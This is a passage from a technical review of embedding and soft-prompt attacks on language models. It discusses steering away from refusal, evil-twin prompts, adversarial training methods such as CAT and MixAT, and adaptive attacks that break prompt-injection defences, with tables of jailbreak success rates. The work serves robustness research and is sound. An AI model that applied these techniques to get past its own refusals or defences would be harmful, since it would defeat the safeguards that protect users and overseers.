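4. Random initial weights from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling into a set without volume. A finite context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all pairs at once.
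5. Training preserves the result, because a step of gradient descent doesn't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, apart from a negligible set of weights.

The theorems in the main text cover gradient descent with step sizes below 1, on the whole dataset or on batches. Most developers use Adam, which would need a separate argument. The result fails if two tokens have identical embeddings, since replacing one with the other then leaves the model's internal state unchanged.

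Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for prompts that share an internal state among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs. They found no two states within 0.000001 of each other. The table gives the distance between the closest two.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
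| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

Distinct states can still be very close. On the R1-Llama scale, the 0.001 in the first row is less than a thousandth of a token embedding's length.

In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no shared state. They count more than 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma 3 1B if both texts in each pair extend the same prompt, but on that basis GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 13 billion.

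If every prompt has its own state, one can work backwards from the states to the prompt. The team's algorithm for this, SipIt, needs the states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state, keeps the token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. PEZ, the search that rounds a continuous prompt at every step, recovered none.

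### States that no prompt reaches

Mishra and colleagues apply the same kind of proof to activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations of one layer while the model runs. With a steering vector $v$ and a strength $\lambda$, the activation at position $i$ becomes

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i; \theta) + \lambda v$$

where $F$ computes the activation from the current token $s_i$ and the earlier steered activations. The usual choice for $v$ is the average activation over prompts with some property minus the average over prompts without it. With harmful and harmless requests, this gives a "refusal direction", and subtracting it makes many chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

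Texts reach only countably many points in activation space, so a shifted activation would need extraordinary luck to land on one of them. The team proves three versions of this, each with probability one over the model's initial weights:

- A random steering vector moves the activation to a point that no prompt reaches.
- A difference of averages does the same, even though it depends on the same weights as the activations.
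- An attacker can choose a vector that makes the steered activation equal a natural one at one position, but the two then differ at the next.

The second version covers the steering vectors people use in practice, and it needs extra assumptions about the two sets of prompts whose activations are averaged. The prompts must vary in length, and neither set may have the same token at the same position in all its prompts. Chat models violate the second assumption because their software wraps every request in the same template, so all prompts begin with the same marker. The conclusion probably still holds. For example, in the part of the proof that compares different final tokens, two sets with the same ending give a steering vector of zero, and the two prompts still get different activations.

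The tests used the chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. For each model, the team steered activations away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten other questions. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered.

That failure means that, in these cases, no text reproduces the steered activations position by position. Nothing precedes the first token, so trying the whole vocabulary there covers the beginning of every possible prompt. A text could still produce one of these activations at a later position, which SipIt doesn't test.

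The nearest token was usually the original one, as with the jailbreak by Li and colleagues. Prompts rebuilt from the nearest tokens gave ordinary, unsteered answers.

Mishra and colleagues tested longer texts by putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a request. In Llama 3.2 1B, 32 or more examples overcame refusals. But the activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added, so the examples seem to overcome refusals in a different way than steering does. In the other two models, the distance stayed flat or rose slightly.

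### Extending the proof to optimized inputs

Mishra and colleagues say that their claim does not extend to soft prompts. An optimized vector that equals no token embedding differs from every text at the input, but two different inputs could still lead to the same state deeper in the model. Ruling out a match there requires an argument.

A random vector almost surely doesn't produce the same final state as any text. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, a model's state is real-analytic in its input vectors as well as its weights. For a fixed trained model, a text $s'$ and a prompt with one free vector $v$, the squared distance between the two final states is therefore a real-analytic function of $v$. It can't be zero for every $v$, because $v$ could equal either of two token embeddings, and those two prompts have different states. The vectors that match $s'$ therefore have zero volume. Since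 there are only countably many texts, the set of vectors that match at least one text also has zero volume.

An attacker's vectors are not random, because they depend on the model's weights. The attack by Schwinn and colleagues is still easy to cover, thanks to its fixed step size. Every optimized vector starts at the embedding $e_!$ of an exclamation mark, and each coordinate moves in steps of $\alpha = 0.001$, so the vector always has the form

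$$v = e_! + \alpha m$$

where $m$ is a list of whole numbers. Fix these numbers for all the optimized vectors, fix a text $s'$, and compare the two states at the last optimized vector. Their squared distance is a real-analytic function of the weights.

The difference between the two states isn't zero for all weights. If all attention and feed-forward steps are switched off and every token has the same embedding, the text's state equals that embedding, while the attack's state differs from it by $\alpha m$. So, unless the last vector is back where it started, the weights that give a match have zero volume for any given text and set of whole numbers. There are only countably many combinations of texts and whole numbers, so the matching weights still have zero volume when taken together. Almost surely, then, no text has exactly the same state at that position, whichever numbers the attack ends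 up with.

This extension makes the same assumptions about training and exact arithmetic as the original theorem. Attacks that use Adam would need a separate proof because they don't move in fixed steps. States at later positions would also need one, because it would have to include an attention head that passes the difference on. The answer is very likely the same in both cases.

### How close a text could come

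All these proofs rule out only exact equality. Two states that differ by $10^{-50}$ count as different, though no computer would register the difference and no behaviour would depend on it.

Computers store activations with finite precision, which makes the theorem false for long prompts. An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, enough to specify about 3,862 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. There are more prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible activation values, so some of these prompts must produce the same value. Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared states in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but a sample of 100,000 prompts would almost certainly miss such cases. There are enough prompts to produce every possible value, but they might produce only a small share of those values.

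A near match takes fewer tokens. Suppose the activations of interest fill a ball of radius $R$ in 4,096 dimensions, and every point in the ball should have a text within a distance of $\varepsilon R$. Small balls of that radius around the texts' activations must then cover the large ball. Each has at most $\varepsilon^{4096}$ of its volume, so covering it takes at least $(1/\varepsilon)^{4096}$ texts. The number of tokens $n$ per text must therefore satisfy

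$$n \ge \frac{4096\,\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 128{,}256}$$

| Largest allowed distance from a text, as a share of $R$ | Tokens per text, at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 37 |
| 50% | 242 |
| 10% | 802 |
| 1% | 1,604 |

Most points in the ball have no 20-token text nearby, and 20 tokens was the length of the longest attack that Schwinn and colleagues tried. Texts of several hundred tokens might cover more of the ball, but that length is a minimum. The activations of real texts surely don't spread evenly, so reaching a particular point could take far more tokens or be impossible.

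Matching the activations at every position is much harder than matching them at one. Each extra token adds 17 bits of choice but another 65,536 bits to match, so the shortfall grows as the text gets longer.

Premise 3 of the argument against embedding attacks, that no text puts the model in the same internal state, is therefore true for steering and for at least one embedding attack if "the same" means exactly the same. Whether a text can come within the tolerance radius matters more for behaviour.

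### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

Exact equality is not a useful test of behaviour either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result of Nikolaou et al. from internal states to output probabilities. Almost surely, two different prompts never give exactly the same probabilities for every answer. By that standard, adding a space to a prompt changes the model's behaviour and no text could replace another, so a useful comparison has to allow some difference.

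Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measure the difference between an original prompt $p^*$ and a replacement $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p^*}\big[\log P(a \mid p^*) - \log P(a \mid p)\big]$$

It compares how probable the two prompts make the same answer $a$, averaged over answers to the original prompt. The team took 100 instructions, sampled 100 answers to each from the chat model Vicuna 7B, and searched for tokens that made those answers as likely as possible. The search used GCG and started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

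One result for "Describe the star formation process." was "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". The table compares such "evil twins" with GPT-4's readable guesses.

| Original prompt | Divergence, GPT-4's guess | Divergence, evil twin |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |

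If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer is about 80 times less likely with the twin than with the original. Over a 100-token answer, that is a difference of about 4.5% per token. With GPT-4's guess, the same answer would be about 12 million times less likely. Twins found this way did better than GPT-4's guesses on 92% of prompts.

The twins also worked on models that the search did not use. GPT-4 rated how well each model's answers fitted the original prompt, and gave its top score to 75% of Gemini Pro's answers and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's, compared with 71% for Vicuna 7B, the model used in the search. Many twins keep informative words from the original prompt, such as "stars" or "aerate soil", probably because the search started from a readable guess.

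Evil twins are evidence that very different texts can have similar effects, which makes it more plausible that some text can reproduce the effect of an optimized vector. This evidence is indirect, because Melamed and colleagues started from behaviour they already knew a text could produce.

### Matching a steered model with text

Steering is a better test because the behaviour starts with a change inside the model. Mishra and colleagues compared it with a very simple token attack that forces the model's answer to begin with the word "Here". They used 572 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

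| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In the first two models, one token achieved nearly the same success rate as steering. A user can enter that token only if the service lets users write the start of the answer. The scoring also seems generous, since Gemma's rate was 47.7% without any attack. Answers can also differ even when the success rates are similar. For example, one of Gemma's "Here" answers opened with a strong warning that the steered answer lacked.

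The model in the last row was trained with disturbed activations, which stopped the "Here" attack but not steering. A different text attack might still have worked.

The team also put a steered answer into the prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. Copying is a trivial case because the prompt already contains the answer, but it shows that identical output doesn't require identical activations.

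### Translating soft prompts into text

Hu and colleagues tried to turn the vectors themselves into text in a study of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. For example, they gave a model a hidden instruction to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those sequences can pick up the preference for cats.

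SALVE first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors to predict the number sequences. It then puts these vectors where the model's standing instructions normally go and asks the model to repeat its instructions. After each sentence, it keeps the candidate texts that best predict the numbers and has the model continue from them.

With Qwen2.5-7B and four animals, the right animal appeared in the resulting text in 18 of 20 runs. With these texts as instructions, the model chose that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instruction and 4% with no instruction.

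A prompt that predicted the numbers well did not necessarily make the model choose the right animal. The original instruction predicted the numbers better than no prompt did, and SALVE's texts achieved 76% of that improvement. GBDA, which uses gradient descent to optimize a probability distribution over tokens, achieved 63%, but with its prompts the model chose the right animal only 9% of the time. Whether two prompts count as equivalent therefore depends heavily on which behaviour is measured.

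The behaviour in this test again came from a text. Hu and colleagues also instilled the trait by steering, and report that SALVE can still recover prompts that express it, though less reliably. So a prompt can express a steered trait even though no text produces the steered states.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on examples of each of several hundred language tasks. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to turn the vectors into a description of the task. On new tasks, they used the best of ten descriptions as a prompt and measured how much the resulting answers overlapped in wording with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored 0.7 on average and the descriptions 0.22, or 32% as much.

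The translation is probably not the main reason for the loss. A quarter of the translated descriptions did at least as well as the true description of the task, and on the training tasks the true descriptions scored only about 0.2. The soft prompts were trained on 450 examples per task, which show the exact form of the answers as well as the task. A fairer comparison would include a long text prompt containing many of those examples.

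*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a similar test, which trained one to three vectors on ten images for each of 20 domains in a model that finds objects in images. The model described the objects with these vectors in place, then condensed its descriptions into a text prompt. The last two columns of the table compare such recovered texts with the original cause of the behaviour.

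| Study | Original cause | Measure | Without it | Recovered text | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A written instruction | Choice of the target animal | 4% | 88% | 98% |
| Kongsomjit and colleagues | 20 vectors | Word overlap with correct answers | Not given | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* | 1 to 3 vectors | Object detection score | 10.8 | 12.5 | 14.7 |

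The 12.5 in the last row overstates how much the text recovered from the vectors. The same procedure without any soft prompt produced a text that scored 12.2, and a difference of 0.3 is well within the variation between runs. The 14.7 is also slightly inflated, because it uses the better of two positions for the vectors, chosen on the test images.

The vectors also outscored their text descriptions when loaded unchanged into a newer model of the same family. They scored 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the texts, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 domains.

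The text recovered almost all of the behaviour when a written instruction had caused it, but much less when vectors had caused it. These studies can't show that the difference comes from the vectors, because a favourite animal is also far easier to put into words than the details of a detection task.

### What a vector can do that a token can't

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares free vectors with tokens in a hand-built transformer. A single free vector could make the transformer output any token sequence of a given length, far more outputs than a single token in the same position could trigger. Trained language models aren't designed to do this, but the experiments that stored whole passages in one vector suggest that they have some of the same capacity.

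They also found a limit that tokens and vectors share. Put one extra position in front of a text, in a model that encodes only relative positions. In the first attention step, a later position gives the extra one a weight $a$ and divides the remaining $1 - a$ among the text's positions in the same proportions as before. If $o$ is the output of an attention head without the extra position and $u$ is what the extra position contributes, the new output is

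$$o' = a\,u + (1-a)\,o$$

This holds whether the extra position contains a token or an optimized vector. Neither can change how much attention the first layer gives each part of the text relative to the others. Petrov and his colleagues conclude that prompts and soft prompts can bring out skills the model already has, but may fail to teach tasks that need new attention patterns.

A longer text might imitate a vector, because with several extra tokens, $u$ in the formula becomes a weighted average of their contributions. However, a vector can produce contributions that no such average can equal, and the text would have to match the vector in all attention heads at once. Later layers make both the vector's effect and any imitation harder to predict.

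Tim Genewein and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found that soft prompts can be effective even in untrained networks. An untrained network has learned nothing about tokens, so the effect can't depend on learned meaning. The researchers conclude that soft prompts manipulate activations in ways that tokens cannot. A soft prompt's success is therefore weak evidence that a text would succeed too.

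### What would show that a behaviour has no textual cause

Premise 4, that no text makes the model behave the same way, is false for many of the refusals that embedding attacks overcome. GCG and the "Here" attack got past refusals in several of the same models or their close relatives. The premise remains an open question for more exact behaviours, such as a soft prompt's full accuracy on a task. The texts found so far fall well short of matching these behaviours, but each search covered a tiny share of the possible texts.

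Anyone trying to establish premise 4 for a particular behaviour has to set a maximum length for the text and exclude texts that already contain the answer.

It is possible to try every very short text. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, which form about 16 billion pairs but 2 quadrillion three-token sequences.

If optimized vectors can produce more distinct outputs than there are texts of a given length, then no text of that length can produce some of those outputs. This counting argument doesn't identify which ones, so it can't show whether a particular output has a matching text.

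A proof could cover longer texts, but the usual kind would fail because it has to show that a model behaves well for every input in a continuous region. A region that includes all the token embeddings may also include the optimized vector, which triggers the behaviour. The proof would have to use the fact that text can reach only isolated points in the region, and no such method exists for large models.

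The most practical evidence that no text causes a behaviour would be a failed search with a known success rate. Researchers could measure that rate by hiding prompts that cause various behaviours and counting how many the search finds. If it found 90% of them and then found no prompt for the behaviour in question, a 50% prior probability that some text causes it would fall to about 9%. This assumes that an unknown prompt would be as easy to find as the hidden ones, so the hidden prompts should include long and unreadable texts as well as short, clear instructions.

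## What embedding attacks show about robustness to text

Some people disregard embedding attacks because success with off-vocabulary vectors doesn't imply that any text would succeed. Others treat them as the strictest test available. They reason that an attacker who can choose any vector can also choose token embeddings, so a model that resists embedding attacks must also resist token attacks.

### The inclusion argument

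Suppose an attacker fills $m$ positions after a request $x$. Let $E$ be the set of token embeddings and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on a harmful target answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Then

$$\inf_{v \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}} \mathcal{L}(x \,\|\, v) \;\le\; \min_{v \in E^m} \mathcal{L}(x \,\|\, v)$$

The left side is the lowest loss any embedding attack can reach, and the right side is the lowest loss any token attack can reach. Suppose the model gives the harmful answer only when the loss is below some threshold. If the left side is above that threshold, no sequence of $m$ tokens after the request will produce the answer.

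The guarantee holds only if the attacker is unrestricted. If a rule keeps $v$ out of part of the space, the left side no longer covers the tokens there. The guarantee also requires the true minimum, whereas gradient descent returns only the lowest loss it found. And it covers only texts that keep the request and add exactly $m$ tokens, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request or puts a page of role-play in front of it. Training may still generalize across lengths. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones, but the inequality doesn't imply this.

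In practice, embedding attacks can bring the loss close to zero. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) ran an unrestricted embedding attack on models they had trained to resist such attacks, and the loss fell to zero on all of them (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*). The defences in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* did no better. A guarantee that holds only if no embedding attack works is therefore of no use for these models.

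Researchers therefore restrict the attack until some models withstand it, which breaks the argument in another way. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes its restriction to a few coordinates as a limit on the number of bits an attacker can set. At 16 bits each, the 112 coordinates still hold 1,792 bits, about 100 times what the choice of one token conveys. But it is very unlikely that any two tokens differ in only those coordinates, so a model could withstand the restricted attack and still fail on a different text.

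### A small ball around each token

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, usually restricts the attacker to a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each token embedding. The attacker can reach a different text only if another token's embedding lies within one of these balls. If all token embeddings have length 1, two embeddings with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, which gives the following thresholds.

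| Radius, in token lengths | Cosine another token needs to be inside |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.955 |
| 1.41 | 0 |

In the Llama 3.2 3B inputs that Liu and colleagues perturbed, the closest pair of tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.93. Even a ball of radius 0.3 would therefore usually contain only the token at its centre, except around near-duplicates such as GPT-J's glitch tokens. A ball would need a radius of about 1.41 to include most of the vocabulary.

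A model that is perfectly robust within small balls is thus guaranteed to handle only one text correctly, the original request. In the four-token model, if an attacker moves each vector of the text (1, 0), (1, 0) by up to 0.01, the product of the summed coordinates stays below 0.05, so the model never misbehaves. But replacing the second token with (0, 1) raises the product to 1.

So robustness within small balls in embedding space does not logically imply robustness against text. Adversarial training is the best test of whether the first leads to the second in practice.

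### Training on vectors that no text can produce

Xhonneux and colleagues wanted the benefits of training on attacks without the cost of searching for tokens. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." It first runs ten steps of an embedding attack, which gives each token of the request its own displacement $\delta_i$ with $\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$ and tries to make $\hat{y}$ likely. It then changes the model's weights to reduce

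$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalizes the harmful answer. The third, computed on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, keeps the model useful. Training then repeats the attack on the updated model. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and uses a loss that discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

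The radius is a fraction of the average size of the model's token embeddings: 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, and 0.1 for Gemma 2B and Phi-3 Mini. The paper's list of settings gives 0.3 for CAT on the last two models. The paper doesn't compare the radius with the distance between tokens, but if "size" means length, a ball of any of these radii around a token contains hardly any other tokens.

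Computing one attack in CAT takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. By the paper's count, a full CAT run takes about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

The table gives success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after training, so each request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works.

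| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
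| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Training on vectors that match no text made GCG much less successful on every model, which is strong evidence that embedding attacks are some guide to text attacks. The results also support caution about inferring a text weakness from an embedding weakness, because Phi-3 Mini with CAPO resisted all three text attacks on all 40 requests, yet an unrestricted embedding attack still brought its loss to zero. The model wasn't fully safe from text, though, since a prompt with 64 examples of compliant answers worked on 17.5% of requests.

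Xhonneux and colleagues also compared several versions of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models, so this is weak evidence that embedding attacks can replace GCG to save compute. The paper is also unclear about the radius. Its main text associates larger balls with more robustness and less usefulness, but its appendix describes the reverse.

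### Mixing text attacks with embedding attacks

Later tests with more attacks were less favourable than these 2024 results. *MixAT* (2025) compared CAT with training on harmful requests rewritten with persuasion techniques to sound acceptable. It also tested a combination of the two, which perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten requests.

The table shows results averaged over Zephyr 7B, Llama 3 8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. In the third row, a request counts as broken if at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeds. The last row uses 250 harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse.

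| | No extra training | Embeddings only (CAT) | Rewritten text only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG succeeds | 68% | 9% | 64% | 12% |
| PAIR succeeds | 86% | 66% | 45% | 3% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 98% | 81% | 83% | 16% |
| Harmless questions answered | 99% | 48% | 86% | 50% |

CAT protects well against suffixes added to the original request but poorly against rewriting. Training on rewritten text alone gives little protection against GCG. Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness, and combining them works much better than using either alone.

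Models trained with CAT or with the combination refuse about half of the harmless questions, so some of their robustness may come from a greater tendency to refuse. The attack results are also noisy. Three rounds of attacks on the same CAT-trained Zephyr succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests.

Combining the two kinds of attack in training works better than alternating between them. *MixAT* trained Zephyr with nine different proportions of rewritten text. On average, at least one attack succeeded on 14% of requests when training perturbed the rewritten requests, compared with 38% when it perturbed only the originals and used the rewritten requests separately.

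Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) take the same idea further in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They argue that balls around a fixed set of requests miss simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. To vary the starting points, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt for a given answer. For each harmful behaviour, the model generates 1,000 prompts that could lead to the harmful answer, and the team keeps the 16 that work best on the target model. Training then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts. The team sets the radius of the ball to infinity and limits the attack only by its number of steps, so the exact radius may matter less than where the attack starts. They report considerably better robustness than methods that use a fixed set of prompts.

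Related methods perturb activations deeper in the model instead of the input. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the attacks these methods use in training elicit too narrow a range of harmful behaviour.

Training on text attacks alone can also work if the search for them is strong enough. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SecPO* on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. They used PAIR to generate up to 240 candidate attacks per example, trained Qwen3.6-27B on the best ones and also changed the loss. An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task then succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on simple fixed injections. Across three adaptive attacks, the stronger training attacks cut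 success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

### Why unreachable points help at all

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the robustness to text attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 Mini with the same kind of loss but without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, falling for one model and rising for the other.

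The *MixAT* ablations on Zephyr best isolate the effect of perturbing embeddings. They compare a model trained only on rewritten requests with one trained on rewritten requests with perturbed embeddings. At least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests for the first model and 12.5% for the second, while GCG alone succeeded on 55% and 2.5%. Both models answered about 94% of the harmless questions, so overcaution can't explain the gap. Moving the vectors to points that no text can reach made the difference. However, the test used only one base model and 40 requests, and the share of harmless questions answered varied by more than ten points between training runs of a similar version.

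The attacks used in training also have to fit the model as it changes. In *MixAT*, attacks prepared in advance on the model before adversarial training gave less protection. At least one test attack succeeded on 55% of requests for Llama 3, compared with 25% when the training attacks were updated as the model changed. The training attacks don't have to be very precise. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single large step per attack protected Gemma from GCG about as well as ten small ones.

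Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, report evidence that the training does more than mislead GCG. The training flattens the model's response near each token, where GCG takes its gradients, so GCG might overlook suffixes that still work. They tested CAT on six models with several attacks, including BEAST, which builds a suffix by sampling tokens from the model and needs no gradients. BEAST's average success rate fell from 49% to 12%, and GCG's from 54% to 14%. But CAT also damaged the models, whose average win rate against an older model's answers to ordinary questions fell from 83% to 47%.

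None of this explains how a ball without a second token in it can protect against other tokens. A rough calculation suggests one answer. Suppose the model's tendency to comply depends linearly on an input vector, with slope $g$, and all token embeddings have length 1. The most harmful move within the ball raises that tendency by $\epsilon\|g\|$. Replacing token $i$ with token $k$ changes it by

$$g \cdot (e_k - e_i)$$

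If the tokens point in random directions relative to $g$, the best of the 128,256 has a cosine of about 0.07 with it, so the best replacement raises the tendency by about $0.07\,\|g\|$. A ball of radius 0.07 allows the same increase, even though replacing the token moves the vector 20 times as far, because most of that longer move is in directions that don't affect the tendency. The radii in Xhonneux and colleagues' main text, 0.05 to 0.1, are about this size.

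This is only a conjecture. Real models don't respond linearly over such distances, and some tokens surely align with $g$ better than chance. But it fits the pattern that CAT protects better against suffixes than against rewriting, because rewriting changes the length and order of the whole request.

*MixAT* offers a different explanation, that perturbing rewritten requests covers more of the space of possible attacks. It supports this by comparing cosine similarities between a handful of prompts, using a separate model that embeds whole texts. The perturbed rewritten request was the least similar to the original, but a few examples can't show that coverage causes the robustness.

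Fu and Wang give a mathematical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from $N$ examples in its prompt. An attacker may alter $M$ of these examples by up to $\rho$ each. For a model trained with embedding perturbations of radius $\epsilon$, they prove that the expected error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

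where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, and Fu and Wang say that this clearly explains why CAT defends against token attacks.

That claim is too strong, because an upper bound on the error can fall without the error itself falling. More importantly, inputs in this model are continuous, and the theorem assumes that they have at least as many coordinates as the embeddings. If the smallest singular value is also above zero, every perturbed embedding is the embedding of some possible input. The theorem therefore leaves out the feature of text that needs explaining, which is that some points in embedding space do not correspond to any text.

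Their experiments don't settle the question either. The theory suggests that very uneven singular values are harmful, so they added a penalty on unevenness, but they also reduced the weight of the safety loss at the same time. GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% on Llama 2 but rose from 12.6% to 16.4% on Vicuna. Varying the strength of the penalty made little difference on the two models where they tried it.

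### When a token search finds nothing

Nearly all the evidence that training protects against adversarial text consists of failed attacks, and an attack can fail because no working text exists or because the search missed it. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives the best reason to take seriously the possibility that searches miss working text. It tests 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

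Two of the defences use prompts to protect agents from injected instructions. One marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A genetic search, in which a language model proposed changes to the injected text, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

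Gradient-guided token search is one of the weaker ways to find adversarial text. It reached a 96% success rate against one defence, but *The Attacker Moves Second* calls current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommends searching in text directly.

The *MixAT* results show how misleading a single failed search can be. On Qwen2.5 14B with CAT, GCG broke 2 of 40 requests, while 37 were broken by at least one of the seven kinds of attack. GCG therefore missed at least 35 of the 37 requests for which a working text existed. If GCG missed that share of vulnerable requests in general, its failure on a request with a 50% chance of being vulnerable would lower that chance only to 49%. The gap is partly because GCG can only append a short suffix, while the other attacks can rewrite the whole prompt, but a test of whether the model is safe from text has to include both kinds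 of attack.

A strong attack can also fail because it makes too few attempts. Chen and colleagues report 8.8% using the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*. This is much better evidence than a failed GCG run, but it applies only to 800 attempts per task.

An embedding attack with many steps and no limit on distance rarely fails, so a failure is informative. A success doesn't distinguish a model that is robust to text attacks from one that isn't.

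### Off-vocabulary vectors from other sources

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker can only supply text. Some attackers can also give a model vectors that don't come from text, and the gap between embeddings and text doesn't protect against these attackers.

| Source of the vectors | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Text sent to a service | The choice of tokens |
| A downloaded copy of the model | Every coordinate of every input vector |
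| An image sent to a service | Pixel values, which an encoder turns into vectors |
| Latent reasoning | The prompt, from which the model computes the vectors |

Anyone who has a model's weights can feed it any vector as input, so embedding attacks threaten open-weight models whether or not a matching text exists. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, so resistance to embedding attacks blocks only one of several ways to attack it.

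Images can carry off-vocabulary vectors into a model on someone else's server. In a common design, an encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each one. These vectors go into the same sequence as the token embeddings, but they almost never equal a row of the token embedding table.

The attacker still can't choose the vectors freely. Suppose an encoder turns a 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. The vectors have about 2.4 million coordinates in total, but they depend only on the image's 338,688 colour values. The combinations of vectors that images can produce therefore take up no volume in the space of all combinations, even if one treats colours as continuous. So an embedding attack on the language model alone may find vectors that no image can produce, just as it finds vectors that no text can produce.

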